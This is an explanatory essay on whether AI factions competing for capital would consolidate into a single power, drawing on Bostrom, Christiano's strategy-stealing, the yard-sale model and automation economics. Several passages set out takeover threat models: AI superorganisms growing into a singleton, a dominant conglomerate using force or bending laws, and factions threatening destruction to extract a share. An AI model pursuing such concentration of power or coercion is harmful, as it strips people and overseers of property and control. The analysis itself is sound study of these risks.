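# Would competition for money among AI factions end in a single power?

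## What consolidation means in an economy of AI factions

An economy of AI factions is a hypothetical economy in which AI systems make most decisions about earning, investing and spending money. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use such scenarios to think about who would hold power once machines can do nearly all work, including running companies and managing investments. A *faction* is one or more AI systems, together with any humans they serve, that pursue a common goal and control their own capital. Examples would include the AI managers of a large company, working for its shareholders, the systems that run a national investment fund, or a group of AI systems that own property outright and answer to nobody.

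The scenario assumes that property rights hold. Courts, or whatever has replaced them, enforce contracts and stop one faction from seizing another's data centres. It also assumes that factions mainly use money to obtain what they need, such as compute (the computing power on which AI systems run), labour, energy and finished goods. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 17* (2015) lists similar conditions in its summary of an earlier, influential version of the scenario: cheap machine substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong protection of property.

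Factions with different goals can follow similar plans for a long time. A faction that wants to restore forests and one that wants to build telescopes both do better with more capital, so both will invest and reinvest, and they will differ only in what they eventually buy. The balance of power depends on each faction's *share*, meaning its capital divided by the capital of all factions. The shares might stay roughly where they began, or one might climb towards 100 per cent.

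### Singletons and multipolar worlds

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term *singleton* in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, which Bostrom says include taxation and the allocation of territory.

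A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. It may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, as long as one agency has final authority. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the long historical growth of human organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nation states and international bodies. He allowed that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make a singleton less likely.

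The alternative is a *multipolar world*, in which several factions hold power and none can dictate to the rest. A multipolar world might not last. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes three ways a singleton could still form if several powers remain after the transition to machine intelligence.

A second technological transition could produce a single power even if the first did not. Suppose two AI projects complete the first transition a few days apart, a gap too short to matter at the time. If machines then do research thousands or millions of times faster than people, the next great breakthrough might take only hours. A lead of a few days could now be enough for a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead in technology or resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Bostrom adds that this effect disappears if espionage and other leaks speed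 up as much as research does, because the follower then catches up just as quickly.

A single power could also emerge through the growth of one organisation. Large firms and states lose much of their strength because their members pursue their own interests. Groups of AI systems that all share one goal would lose less. Bostrom, drawing on an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, calls these groups superorganisms. They could keep benefiting from scale at sizes where human organisations begin to suffer, and one of them might grow into a singleton.

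The remaining route to a single power is a treaty. Powers that want to avoid wars and arms races have good reason to sign one, but a treaty over vital interests needs an enforcer strong enough to overrule any signatory, and that enforcer would in effect be a singleton. Cheating is also hard to detect, and the parties may never agree on how to divide the gains. Bostrom thinks advanced AI might greatly reduce some of these obstacles, though he is less sure it would make the bargaining easier.

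Ordinary commerce enters this list only through the economies of scale that superorganisms would enjoy. Nobody in it reaches the top just by earning more than the others and buying them up. Yet a singleton could in principle form that way, without anyone planning it. The blog essay *Paths to singleton* offers a simple model in which every agent tries to make its own power grow as fast as possible. In some versions of that world, a singleton is impossible or would take far too many resources. In others, it is possible but takes an extraordinary effort, and in still others it is so easy that one forms even though nobody sets out to create it. Competition for money bears mostly on this last case. Each faction seeks a good return, but their combined investments might still put one of them in charge.

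### One owner, one manager, one ruler

People who predict that capital will "consolidate" may mean any of three outcomes. *Consolidation of ownership* means that one faction comes to own nearly all capital. *Consolidation of control* means that one management directs nearly all capital, whoever is entitled to the profits. A *singleton* is one power with the authority to set the rules, including the rules about who owns what. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and a small example shows why that is a mistake.

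Suppose four factions, A, B, C and D, have 40, 25, 20 and 15 units of capital, and each runs its own factories and data centres. A proves somewhat better at management, so all four agree to pool their assets in a single company under A's direction, with shares in proportion to what each put in. One management now directs all 100 units, but A still owns 40 per cent of the company, B 25, C 20 and D 15. If the company doubles in value, their holdings grow to 80, 50, 40 and 30 units, and their percentages stay the same.

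The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, puts a number on the difference. It adds up the squares of the shares, so that it equals 1 when one party has everything and falls towards 0 as holdings spread out. For ownership the sum is

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.285

both before and after the merger. For control it jumps from 0.285 to 1.

B, C and D have given up a lot in this deal, since they no longer direct any factories, but they have not given up everything. If the company pays dividends, each can spend its dividends on its own goal, so the forest faction can still plant forests. If the shares carry votes, the three together hold 60 per cent and can dismiss A's management, although A needs only one ally to outvote the other two.

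Both protections depend on someone outside the company, such as a court, a state or an armed coalition, who will enforce the dividend and the vote against A. If A's management becomes strong enough to overrule that enforcer, B's shares are worth whatever A chooses to pay on them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues more generally in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that wealth and capital ownership lose their meaning under a singleton, because people hold property only at the singleton's whim.

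A ruler need not own much. The enforcer in Bostrom's treaty might have no capital beyond its police and computers, and a democratic world republic could govern millions of separate owners. Even a faction with 95 per cent of all capital would not be a singleton as long as some government could tax it or break it up.

Human economies have long kept ownership and control apart. Shares in American public companies were traditionally spread among many holders. According to *Fragmentation of Shareholder Power* (2026), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means identified the resulting separation of ownership from control in 1932 as a key source of agency problems, the conflicts that arise when managers serve themselves at the owners' expense. Index funds are a more recent case. They invest the money of a great many savers in a fixed basket of shares, but according to *Oligopolistic Competition, Fund Proliferation,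 and Asset Prices*, the five largest fund families manage more than 80 per cent of the American market for such funds, whether the funds hold large, medium-sized or small companies. The top five's portion of the market has been roughly steady over time, which shows that control can become concentrated and then remain at about the same level.

### The argument for a single conglomerate

*If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues in six steps that an economy of this kind ends with one company. Its premises are that the race to build powerful AI is over, that anyone with money can buy the use of the technology, and that every investor, from the chief executive to the pensioner, tells it to earn the highest possible return.

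1. Everyone has the same AI. No investor has a better adviser than any other, so the early differences come from luck, starting capital and who moves first.
2. Everyone finds the good opportunities. There are thousands of promising ideas at the start, with high but varied returns. Agents that are equally clever and similarly placed then reach similar conclusions about which ideas are best, and the market leaders leave almost no gaps, because they hardly ever set a wrong price or do a job badly.
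3. Newcomers cannot enter the best markets. The essay's example is the factory for advanced chips, which takes enormous capital, years of accumulated know-how and control over scarce supplies. The firms already in the market know exactly how far they can raise prices before a rival would find it worthwhile to build.
4. The fastest compounder reinvests in the next market. Only a faction with large earnings elsewhere can pay its way over such a barrier, so profits from one protected market buy entry into another.
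5. No size is inefficient. Human firms become sloppy as they grow, partly because their managers can attend to only so many problems. An AI can copy itself and attend to all of them.
6. The leader merges with its remaining rivals or outspends them.

Consolidation stops, if it stops at all, when one conglomerate owns everything worth owning. In the essay, somebody might corner a scarce resource such as copper, but other agents could invent better ways to scan for it and find unknown deposits. Even a superintelligent AI could not predict returns precisely, so chance would decide a good deal. People whose agents made lucky choices in the first few minutes would end up with enormous holdings, and others would have almost nothing, although every dollar invested would have earned something.

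This is consolidation of control in the terms set out above. The essay's final company has "a mix of shareholders", many of them tiny, and their claims survive. A reader commenting on the essay doubts that those claims would survive for long. The reader argues that large differences in money turn into differences in power, because the big corporation could bend the laws in its favour, charge small shareholders monopoly prices for something they need, or use force once its advantage was great enough. These steps, which the essay leaves out, would turn the single manager into a single ruler.

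Millidge expects the opposite outcome, a fairly stable oligopoly of AIs, because weaker powers would band together against any leader.

The argument depends much more on some of its six steps than on others. It depends little on equal access to AI. The essay drops that assumption towards the end, on the ground that the leading laboratories get the strongest systems first, and the change only gives one faction a head start. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that richer people and companies may be able to afford more powerful agents, and that preliminary studies suggest more capable agents negotiate significantly better deals. Unequal access to AI would therefore probably speed up consolidation.

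The assumption that newcomers cannot enter the most profitable markets matters far more. If they could, returns there would fall towards the ordinary level, and the leader would lose the surplus that pays for its next purchase. The claim that organisations made of AI copies can keep growing without becoming unwieldy matters just as much, because otherwise growth would stall and leave several conglomerates. A leader that cannot outgrow its rivals also needs them to agree to a merger. The leader moves towards owning nearly everything if it outspends its rivals until they dwindle, but gains only control if it merges with them in exchange for shares. The essay's argument also depends on the unstated premise that no government or alliance steps in while the conglomerate grows.

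The essay's first step is also in some tension with its conclusion. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that starts from nearly the same place. If everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same rate of return, and the distribution of wealth stays approximately fixed however fast the economy grows. For a single conglomerate to emerge from that starting point, one faction has to keep earning a higher return on its capital than the others. The essay relies on closed markets and unlimited size to explain why one would.

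## Why equal returns on capital would keep shares constant

Simple arithmetic shows how far one faction's return has to exceed the others', and for how long, before that faction owns nearly everything.

### The share equation

Let s stand for a faction's share, g for the growth rate of its capital, and G for the average growth rate of all factions, with each one counted in proportion to its share. The speed at which the share changes is then

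ds/dt = s(g − G)

The faction's own capital grows at rate g and the total at rate G, so only the difference moves the share.

If the four factions with 40, 25, 20 and 15 units of capital all grow at 5 per cent a year, G is also 5 per cent and their shares stay constant. If A grows at 7 per cent and the others at 5, G is 5.8 per cent. A's share then rises at 0.40 × 1.2 = 0.48 percentage points a year, and the combined share of B, C and D falls at the same rate.

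Biologists know this as the replicator equation, and Metcalfe (1994) applied the same principles to competing firms in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*. Fisher's principle, in its simplest form, is that G rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates. The average therefore climbs towards the leader's own rate, and the leader's gains slow as it comes to make up most of the average.

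The ratio of two factions' capital changes by a factor of e^((difference in growth rates) × time). If they start equal, the ratio must rise from 1 to 99 for one of them to hold 99 per cent of their combined capital. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes 4.6 / 0.02 = 230 years if their annual growth rates differ by 2 percentage points, and 23 years if they differ by 20.

Raising both growth rates by the same amount doesn't change the wait. Continuous growth rates of 3 and 5 per cent give the same 230 years as rates of 103 and 105 per cent. But a faster economy may well have wider gaps between growth rates. If AI multiplied every growth rate by ten, 3 and 5 per cent would become 30 and 50, and the wait would shrink to 23 years.

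A faction can also grow rich while losing share. After 230 years at 3 per cent, the slower faction has nearly a thousand times its original capital but owns 1 per cent of the total. The blog essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a faster example, in which one investment firm triples its money every year while its rival doubles its own. If they started with equal amounts, the faster firm's share of their combined money would pass 99 per cent in the twelfth year.

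### When growth depends on size

So far each growth rate has been a fixed number. It might also depend on how much capital a faction already has. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry studied this possibility for molecules that copy themselves, and then carried the mathematics over to money. In the formula of von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, capital c grows according to

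dc/dt = i c^p

where i measures how efficiently the owner uses capital and p sets the effect of size. Dividing by c gives the growth rate, g = i c^(p − 1). The table uses i = 5 per cent and measures capital in euros.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of €1,000 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Growth rate of €1 million | 1.3% | 5% | 20% |
| Equally efficient factions | Shares converge | Shares hold | Shares diverge |
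| One faction more efficient | It gets a larger share, but the others survive | It ends with nearly everything, however small it began | The winner depends on efficiency and starting size |

*Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) extends these results to any number of competitors and calls them survival of everyone, survival of the fittest and survival of the first.

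Small departures from p = 1 greatly change growth over a century. At p = 1 and a rate of 5 per cent, any sum grows 148-fold. At p = 0.95, according to von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's figures, €1,000 grows 26-fold and €1 billion only 5.5-fold.

Convergence may be less orderly in practice. Mazzucato (1997) first simulated firms whose costs depended on their market share, and found the standard result of one equilibrium when size is a handicap and several when it is an advantage. When she then let size affect how quickly a firm cut its costs, the handicap on large firms made market shares turbulent, with no tendency to settle.

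In the middle column, growth rates don't depend on size, but shares stay constant only if the factions are also equally efficient. With p = 1, a faction that is 10 per cent more efficient than its rival eventually holds nearly all the capital. With p = 1/2, the same advantage leaves it with 1.21 times its rival's capital, or about 55 per cent of the total. Constant shares are therefore fragile, and they require some reason why no faction would stay more efficient than the others.

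### The strategy-stealing argument

The best-known reason is that factions can copy each other. In game theory, a strategy-stealing argument shows that a player cannot be at a disadvantage, because they could adopt any winning strategy their opponent had.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version for groups in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*. Each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed prize into portions that add up to 1. The rules are symmetric, so players who swapped actions would also swap portions. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the division.

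Suppose that 10 of 100 players form one coalition and the other 90 form another. The 90 split into nine groups of ten, and each group chooses its actions by the same method as the rival coalition, using the same probabilities for any random choices. All ten groups are now playing the same way under symmetric rules, so each expects a tenth of the prize and the majority expects nine tenths, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

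A coalition with half the players can secure half the prize, one with two thirds can secure two thirds, and so on. A coalition whose size falls between these fractions may get less than its proportional share. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two thirds can get no more than half.

One of Taylor's two theorems, the more worrying one for small factions facing a large one, is that minorities get no guarantee. She describes a game in which every player names a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything, since an outsider has one chance in a thousand of guessing it.

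Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the argument to the real world. Suppose AI systems with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. If people formed 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as those AI systems, then by symmetry people should end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. This relies on what he calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is that whatever the AI systems could do to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people could gain about as much by equivalent means. The influence has to be flexible, so that its holders can decide later what to use it for.

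Money is the easiest case because factions with different values can invest it in the same way. The forest faction and the telescope faction can buy the same stocks and earn the same return. Christiano thinks this is true of most ways of gathering resources. He is less sure about politics, where an obscure parliamentary rule might help one set of values without giving others an equivalent option.

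The assumption is only that a matching strategy exists. Somebody still has to find it and use it in time, and imitation may come too late. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, the computer scientist Wei Dai, a critic of the assumption, gives as an example his own failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies. Christiano pictures both sides searching equally well for good plans, so that neither has to wait to copy the other's moves.

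There are also more ordinary obstacles to copying a rival's strategy. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that wants to match a competitor's returns. The competitor may hide its methods, or the fund may lack the machine-learning engineers to carry them out. Enough detail can make up for missing skill, though, because a fund with the competitor's source code and data could run the same system without those engineers. Taylor adds that good moves depend on circumstances. The owner of a copper mine gains little by repeating the moves of a faction that owns a port, and has to copy how that faction makes decisions instead.

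### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build AI that does what they want, and so could not match AI systems that pursue other goals. The definition of a faction excludes this problem, because a faction's systems share a goal with the people they serve. Several of the others would still affect an economy of factions.

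Some strategies work only at a certain size. A majority can copy a minority's strategy by splitting up, but a faction with 1 per cent of all capital cannot copy a plan that needs 60 per cent. A small side can also benefit from being more united. AI systems that can state their goals precisely might merge into one efficient coalition, while people who cannot agree fail to form the 99 coalitions needed to match it. Christiano replies that the efficiency gained by merging limits the damage, and that people who want flexible influence already have tolerable ways of running things jointly. His reply depends on his guess about how much factions would gain from unity and size, and increasing returns would weaken it.

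Other failures come from goals that are harder to serve. A faction that wants to keep people alive is more vulnerable than one that wants to make paperclips, because an enemy can threaten the people. If its goal is to do whatever they want, it also has to protect them from manipulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, adds moral rules, such as a refusal to lie or steal, and the effort of making sure that one's successors keep one's values. Christiano answers that people could, in an extreme case, go into storage to be revived later, and could limit their contacts to controlled settings. He admits that they might refuse to do so.

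The effect of any such cost in the share equation depends mainly on whether the cost grows with the faction. Feeding a fixed number of people takes a fixed amount, which soon becomes trivial for a faction whose capital doubles every year. But a rule against profitable lies may lower the return on every new investment, and so hold down g permanently.

Factions may also differ in how much they consume. In another of Christiano's examples, AI systems hold 1 per cent of resources and spend all of it on long-run influence, while people hold 99 per cent and spend only a tenth of it that way. The amounts spent are then 1 and 9.9, so the AI systems get about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might even take back by taxing savers.

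That is right if people set aside a tenth at the start and leave it to grow. If they keep drawing on the same capital year after year, their impatience permanently lowers its growth rate. A growth gap of one percentage point would cut their share from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 920 years.

Similarly, a faction that does not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano doubts that this matters much, since causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident, though he says technology could change that. Carlsmith points out that a faction may gain an edge by being less reflective, even when it is making mistakes by its own standards.

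### Threats and waste

Copying can also fail because a rival would rather destroy what is at stake than share it. In Christiano's example, 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. The other 99 per cent cannot credibly make the same threat because they care about the world. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is.

Wei Dai built a small game to show how such a threat works. At most one of two players, A and B, can win.

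| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives that player a 60 per cent chance of winning; otherwise both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice, and if both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without either player pressing the button. Both players had the same button, but only A cared what happened if the other won. Taylor's proof does not cover this game, because the players' payoffs do not add up to a constant.

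One reply to Wei Dai was that once people had solved alignment, the real contest would be close to unit-sum, at least for those who care mainly about resources in the distant future. He answered with another model, in which two players each own half of a galaxy and burn part of their share in a race for a second galaxy. Each does best by burning half of what it has, so they end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each, whereas a truce would have left them with 1 each.

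That race is wasteful, but it does not concentrate capital, since each player owns half of what remains. Carlsmith makes the same distinction more generally. In what he calls negative-sum dynamics, such as arms races, everyone would be better off with an agreement, and he is fairly hopeful that better technology will help people reach one. But strategy-stealing fails when one side has a lasting advantage, and that side may gain nothing from an agreement. Where courts can punish threats and sabotage, differences in spending, costs and size affect the division of capital more than the button game does.

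Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to use as an approximation. He adds that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of having to copy it. Some readers of his list concluded that the assumption is mostly false. For an economy of factions, the approximation seems reasonable over a few decades if growth rates differ only slightly, but small errors in it add up over centuries or in a much faster economy.

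### Factions that want growth for its own sake

Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival that values growth itself, and he calls such values "locust-like". A faction with these values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Even a faction that wanted to make paperclips would object to that, because it would want the galaxy for paperclips. Unlike the locust-like faction, it would welcome a truce in a wasteful race.

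The commercial counterpart is a faction that reinvests everything it earns forever. The forest faction can match its growth, but only by postponing its forests for as long as the competition lasts. One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness, since they give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. If the money belongs to one machine that wants staples and another that wants paperclips, the market will supply staples and paperclips.

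Carlsmith concedes that he gets to choose the rival in this argument. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over one's own, but rivals with such an advantage may never arise. A commenter on the talk guessed that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, which would let other factions keep what they have.

Carlsmith also doesn't think competitors always fall into a single ranking. A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. In the share equation, each faction's growth rate would then depend on which others were in the market, and the lead could pass from one faction to another without any of them winning outright.

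His remedy is to stop factions with locust-like values from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. This might mean enforced limits on growth, reproduction or military power. Such limits frighten him because they could also bring totalitarian rule or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures would need many of them. Whoever enforced them on every faction would be in much the same position as the enforcer of Bostrom's treaty.

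## How luck, patience and better forecasts concentrate capital

A long enough series of fair bets will leave one faction with all the capital, even if no faction has a monopoly, earns more because of its size, or wants growth as badly as Carlsmith's locusts do.

### Fair bets with one winner

The physicist Anirban Chakraborti, in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (2002), simulated 1,000 traders who had 1,000 units of money between them. At each step, two random traders each put up as much money as the poorer one owned, and chance decided how they split the pot, with no advantage to either. After 15 million trades, fewer than 1 per cent of the traders held all the money. Chakraborti expected that, with unlimited time, one trader would end up with all of it.

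The science writer Brian Hayes named this the yard-sale model. In an older model, as *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014) recounts, the loser handed over a fraction of their own wealth, so a rich trader risked far more than a poor one. Hayes called that the theft-and-fraud model, because nobody would willingly trade with a poorer partner. According to *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025), the greater risk to the rich makes wealth settle into a stable distribution. In the yard-sale model, the stake depends on the poorer party's wealth, so both sides risk the same sum and the rich no longer face the larger losses that limited their wealth.

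Suppose faction B repeatedly stakes 20 per cent of its capital on a fair coin against a richer faction A. A win multiplies B's capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each leaves B with 96 per cent of what it had. The expected change in the logarithm of its capital is

½ (ln 1.2 + ln 0.8) ≈ −0.020

or a loss of about 2 per cent per round. After 50 wins and 50 losses, B has 13 per cent of its original capital. The average over all possible histories does not fall, but only because a few extraordinarily lucky ones hold it up. If A is ten times as rich as B, the same stake is only 2 per cent of A's capital and costs A about 0.02 per cent per round. A can therefore sit through a losing streak that would ruin B.

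In *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, the mathematicians Börgers and Greengard (2023) give a short proof that one trader always ends up with everything. They track the sum of squared shares, which is the Herfindahl index. A fair bet in which a fraction ω of all wealth changes hands raises the expected index by 2ω². For example, the four factions with 40, 25, 20 and 15 units have an index of 0.285. When B stakes a fifth of its capital against A, the index moves to 0.305 if A wins or 0.275 if B wins, for an average of 0.290. Since the index cannot exceed 1, these expected increases must shrink towards zero, and so must the stakes. The stakes shrink that far only when every faction but one has almost nothing left to bet.

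Each faction's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, because its expected share never changes and its final share must be either 0 or 1. A therefore wins with a probability of 40 per cent and D with 15 per cent. Caution does not change these odds if it only means smaller stakes. A faction that bets half as much as the others when it is the poorer party still has the same chance of winning.

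### How much a tax would help

Börgers and Greengard point out that any tax on wealth, however small, prevents complete concentration if the revenue is shared equally among everyone. But with four factions, a tax of 1 per cent per round guarantees each only 0.25 per cent of the total wealth, so one faction could still hold more than 99 per cent.

A more informative condition comes from Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*. They add two parameters to the yard-sale model. The first, τ, sets how quickly redistribution pulls every fortune towards the average. The second, ζ, measures the advantage that wealth brings: the richer party wins more than half the time, and its edge grows in proportion to the gap in wealth. In a large population, the richest trader's long-run share is

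1 − τ/ζ if ζ is greater than τ, and practically zero otherwise.

If the advantage is twice as strong as redistribution, one trader ends up with half of all wealth. A share of 90 per cent requires an advantage ten times as strong as redistribution, and 99 per cent requires one a hundred times as strong. The share rises gradually because the model assumes that the advantage grows with the wealth gap. In an earlier model, the richer party had the same advantage however small the gap, and wealth went straight from being widely spread to having a single owner once the advantage passed the threshold.

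Simulations with 64 to 512 traders came close to the formula, but the fit was worse for small groups, so an economy with only four or five factions might depart from it considerably. Boghosian and colleagues also suggest that most modern countries may already be past the threshold. They infer this from the Gini coefficient for wealth, which lies between 0.6 and 0.8 in most countries. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The researchers concede that τ is hard to relate to real data. Many other things could also produce such figures.

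### Who would take these bets

In the yard-sale model, total wealth is fixed and traders have to bet. Real factions could refuse to bet. A faction whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its capital would turn down the 20 per cent coin toss, because taking it would be as bad as losing 2 per cent of its capital for certain.

Factions can't avoid some risks, such as whether a new factory or drug will succeed, but they can pool them. Suppose ten equal factions each have an independent project that will raise or lower their capital by 20 per cent. If they share the results, the cost of the risk falls from about 2 per cent per round to about 0.2 per cent. They also all earn the same return, so their shares of total capital don't change. Pooling requires enforceable contracts and honest reports of each project's results.

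Factions have no reason to be so careful if they value resources linearly, meaning that the millionth unit of capital is worth as much to them as the first. They are indifferent to fair bets and will accept any bet with even a slight edge, whatever the stake. For example, if a project doubles the money put into it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses it all, a linear faction invests everything in each round, because that raises its expected capital by 20 per cent per round. After ten rounds, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of holding 1,024 times its original capital and a 99.4 per cent chance of holding nothing.

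A faction that follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake a fifth of its capital each round and typically grow by about 2 per cent per round. But among 100 linear factions, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one survives ten rounds. If only one survives, and there are also 100 Kelly factions that each started with the same amount, the survivor would hold about 87 per cent of all the capital.

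A linear faction that got ahead would probably not keep its lead for long, because the next failed project would wipe it out. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, argues that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, those who invest in an approximately Kelly-like way almost certainly end up with nearly everything in the long run. Linear factions therefore matter mostly while one of them is ahead, because it might then turn its money into more permanent power. The size of available projects also limits them, since no single investment could absorb 87 per cent of the world's capital.

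Trammell and Patel advise small investors who want a noticeable share of the future to take unusual risks. They add that such investors will probably go bust, but have no other hope of catching up.

### The most patient owner

Patience can concentrate capital even without luck. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people discount the future at different rates, society will divide into two classes, with the thrifty living in comfort and everyone else at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. The households in his model earn wages and cannot borrow against future ones. Each has a fixed rate of impatience, which is the return it requires to put off spending.

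Suppose the most patient household needs a return of 3 per cent a year to keep saving, and all the others need 4. While capital earns more than 4 per cent, everyone saves. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less to output and the return falls. Below 4 per cent, the less patient households start to spend their capital, but the most patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3 per cent. By then it owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

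Differences in patience produce a single owner only when one faction is more patient than all the others. If several households tie for most patient, they share the capital, and nothing in the model makes one of them overtake the rest. Ten factions that all reinvest everything would be tied in this way.

### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel's essay is mainly about why such differences mattered less in the past. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to increase until a war or a wasteful heir reduces it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about history, because capital was of little use without workers. For example, somebody with two hands gains little from a third hammer. When the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, so part of the benefit went to people who owned nothing.

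Considerable evidence supports this. Owners of capital have received 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries, with no lasting upward trend for most of that time. The essay also cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have been a poor substitute for workers, at least in the United States.

Full automation would mean that the supply of workers no longer limits how much capital can be put to use, because robots could build, run and repair other robots. The return on capital then need not fall much as capital accumulates, and the owners' share of total income approaches 100 per cent. *Uneven Growth*, a theoretical study, finds a similar effect well short of full automation, with automation raising inequality partly by raising the return on wealth.

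Factions that save more then gain a growing share of capital. Suppose one faction reinvests 90 per cent of its income and another 80 per cent. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, they grow at 4.5 and 4 per cent, and the first takes about 920 years to go from half of their combined capital to 99 per cent. If capital earns 50 per cent, they grow at 45 and 40 per cent, and it takes only about 92 years. The time shortens because the second faction spends more as its income rises. If both spent a fixed percentage of their capital, a higher return would not shorten it.

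According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would hold steady if everyone had the same saving rate, returns and taxes, and there were no shocks. Even then, they think the Gini coefficient for income would be perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect both saving rates and returns to differ. The rich have tended to save more, and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Such companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today.

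Very patient people have existed without taking over the economy. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell attributed this to heirs who squandered fortunes and foundations that spent them. A faction of AI systems need not die or have heirs, and Trammell and Patel think AI agents may find it much easier than people do to commit to a policy such as saving. Patel argued that if even a couple of owners wanted to accumulate without limit, their part of the economy would outgrow everything else.

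Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, objected in the same interview that human preferences rarely work like this. He said people eventually have enough, and that the great industrialists of the past bought things and built libraries, partly to win admiration. He agreed that the argument holds for anyone who wants to accumulate wealth for its own sake, and did not respond to the claim that a few exceptions would be enough.

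His objection is weaker for AI factions, whose goals need not resemble human ones. On Trammell's account, how much an owner saves depends on whether the owner runs out of uses for capital. The forest faction may have little reason to save once trees cover all the suitable land, while the telescope faction can always build a bigger telescope. A taste for costly human services doesn't affect saving if the owner's desire for more capital fades at the same rate as everyone else's.

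### Replies from economists

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied that Trammell and Patel had jumped to an extreme case. He argues that workers' share of income can fall to zero only if labour becomes worthless at every task or capital grows without bound. For capital to grow without bound, its return must always exceed depreciation plus savers' impatience, however much capital accumulates. Shortages of land or energy could end that growth, and progress could end it too, because next year's AI makes this year's equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors lose about 30 per cent of their value each year, compared with 5 to 10 per cent under the old rule of thumb for capital in general.

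Albrecht thinks it quite plausible that capital owners' share of income will rise to 60 or 70 per cent and then stop. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (2024), Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens study an economy in which machines gradually take over every task, and derive a condition that determines whether capital owners end up with all income. Complete automation in the long run does not by itself guarantee that they will. If owners do receive all income, Bond and Kremens favour a tax-funded basic income.

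These replies are mostly about how income is divided between workers and owners. They give much less reason to expect that capital will stay spread among many owners. In Albrecht's more moderate scenario, accumulation stops when the net return falls to savers' rate of impatience, which he assumes for simplicity is the same for all of them. If their rates differ, the less patient factions eventually sell all their capital to the most patient, as in Becker's model, even though workers would keep their wages.

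Faster depreciation does not help slower-growing factions catch up either, because it lowers every faction's net return by the same amount. The gap in growth rates stays the same if factions spend a fixed percentage of their capital. It narrows if they spend a fixed fraction of their net income, but this only delays the concentration of capital.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists further assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including lasting respect for property rights at any scale and continued human ownership of most capital. The second matters a great deal to people, but the arithmetic is the same whether the patient owner is a machine or a family.

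### Better forecasts

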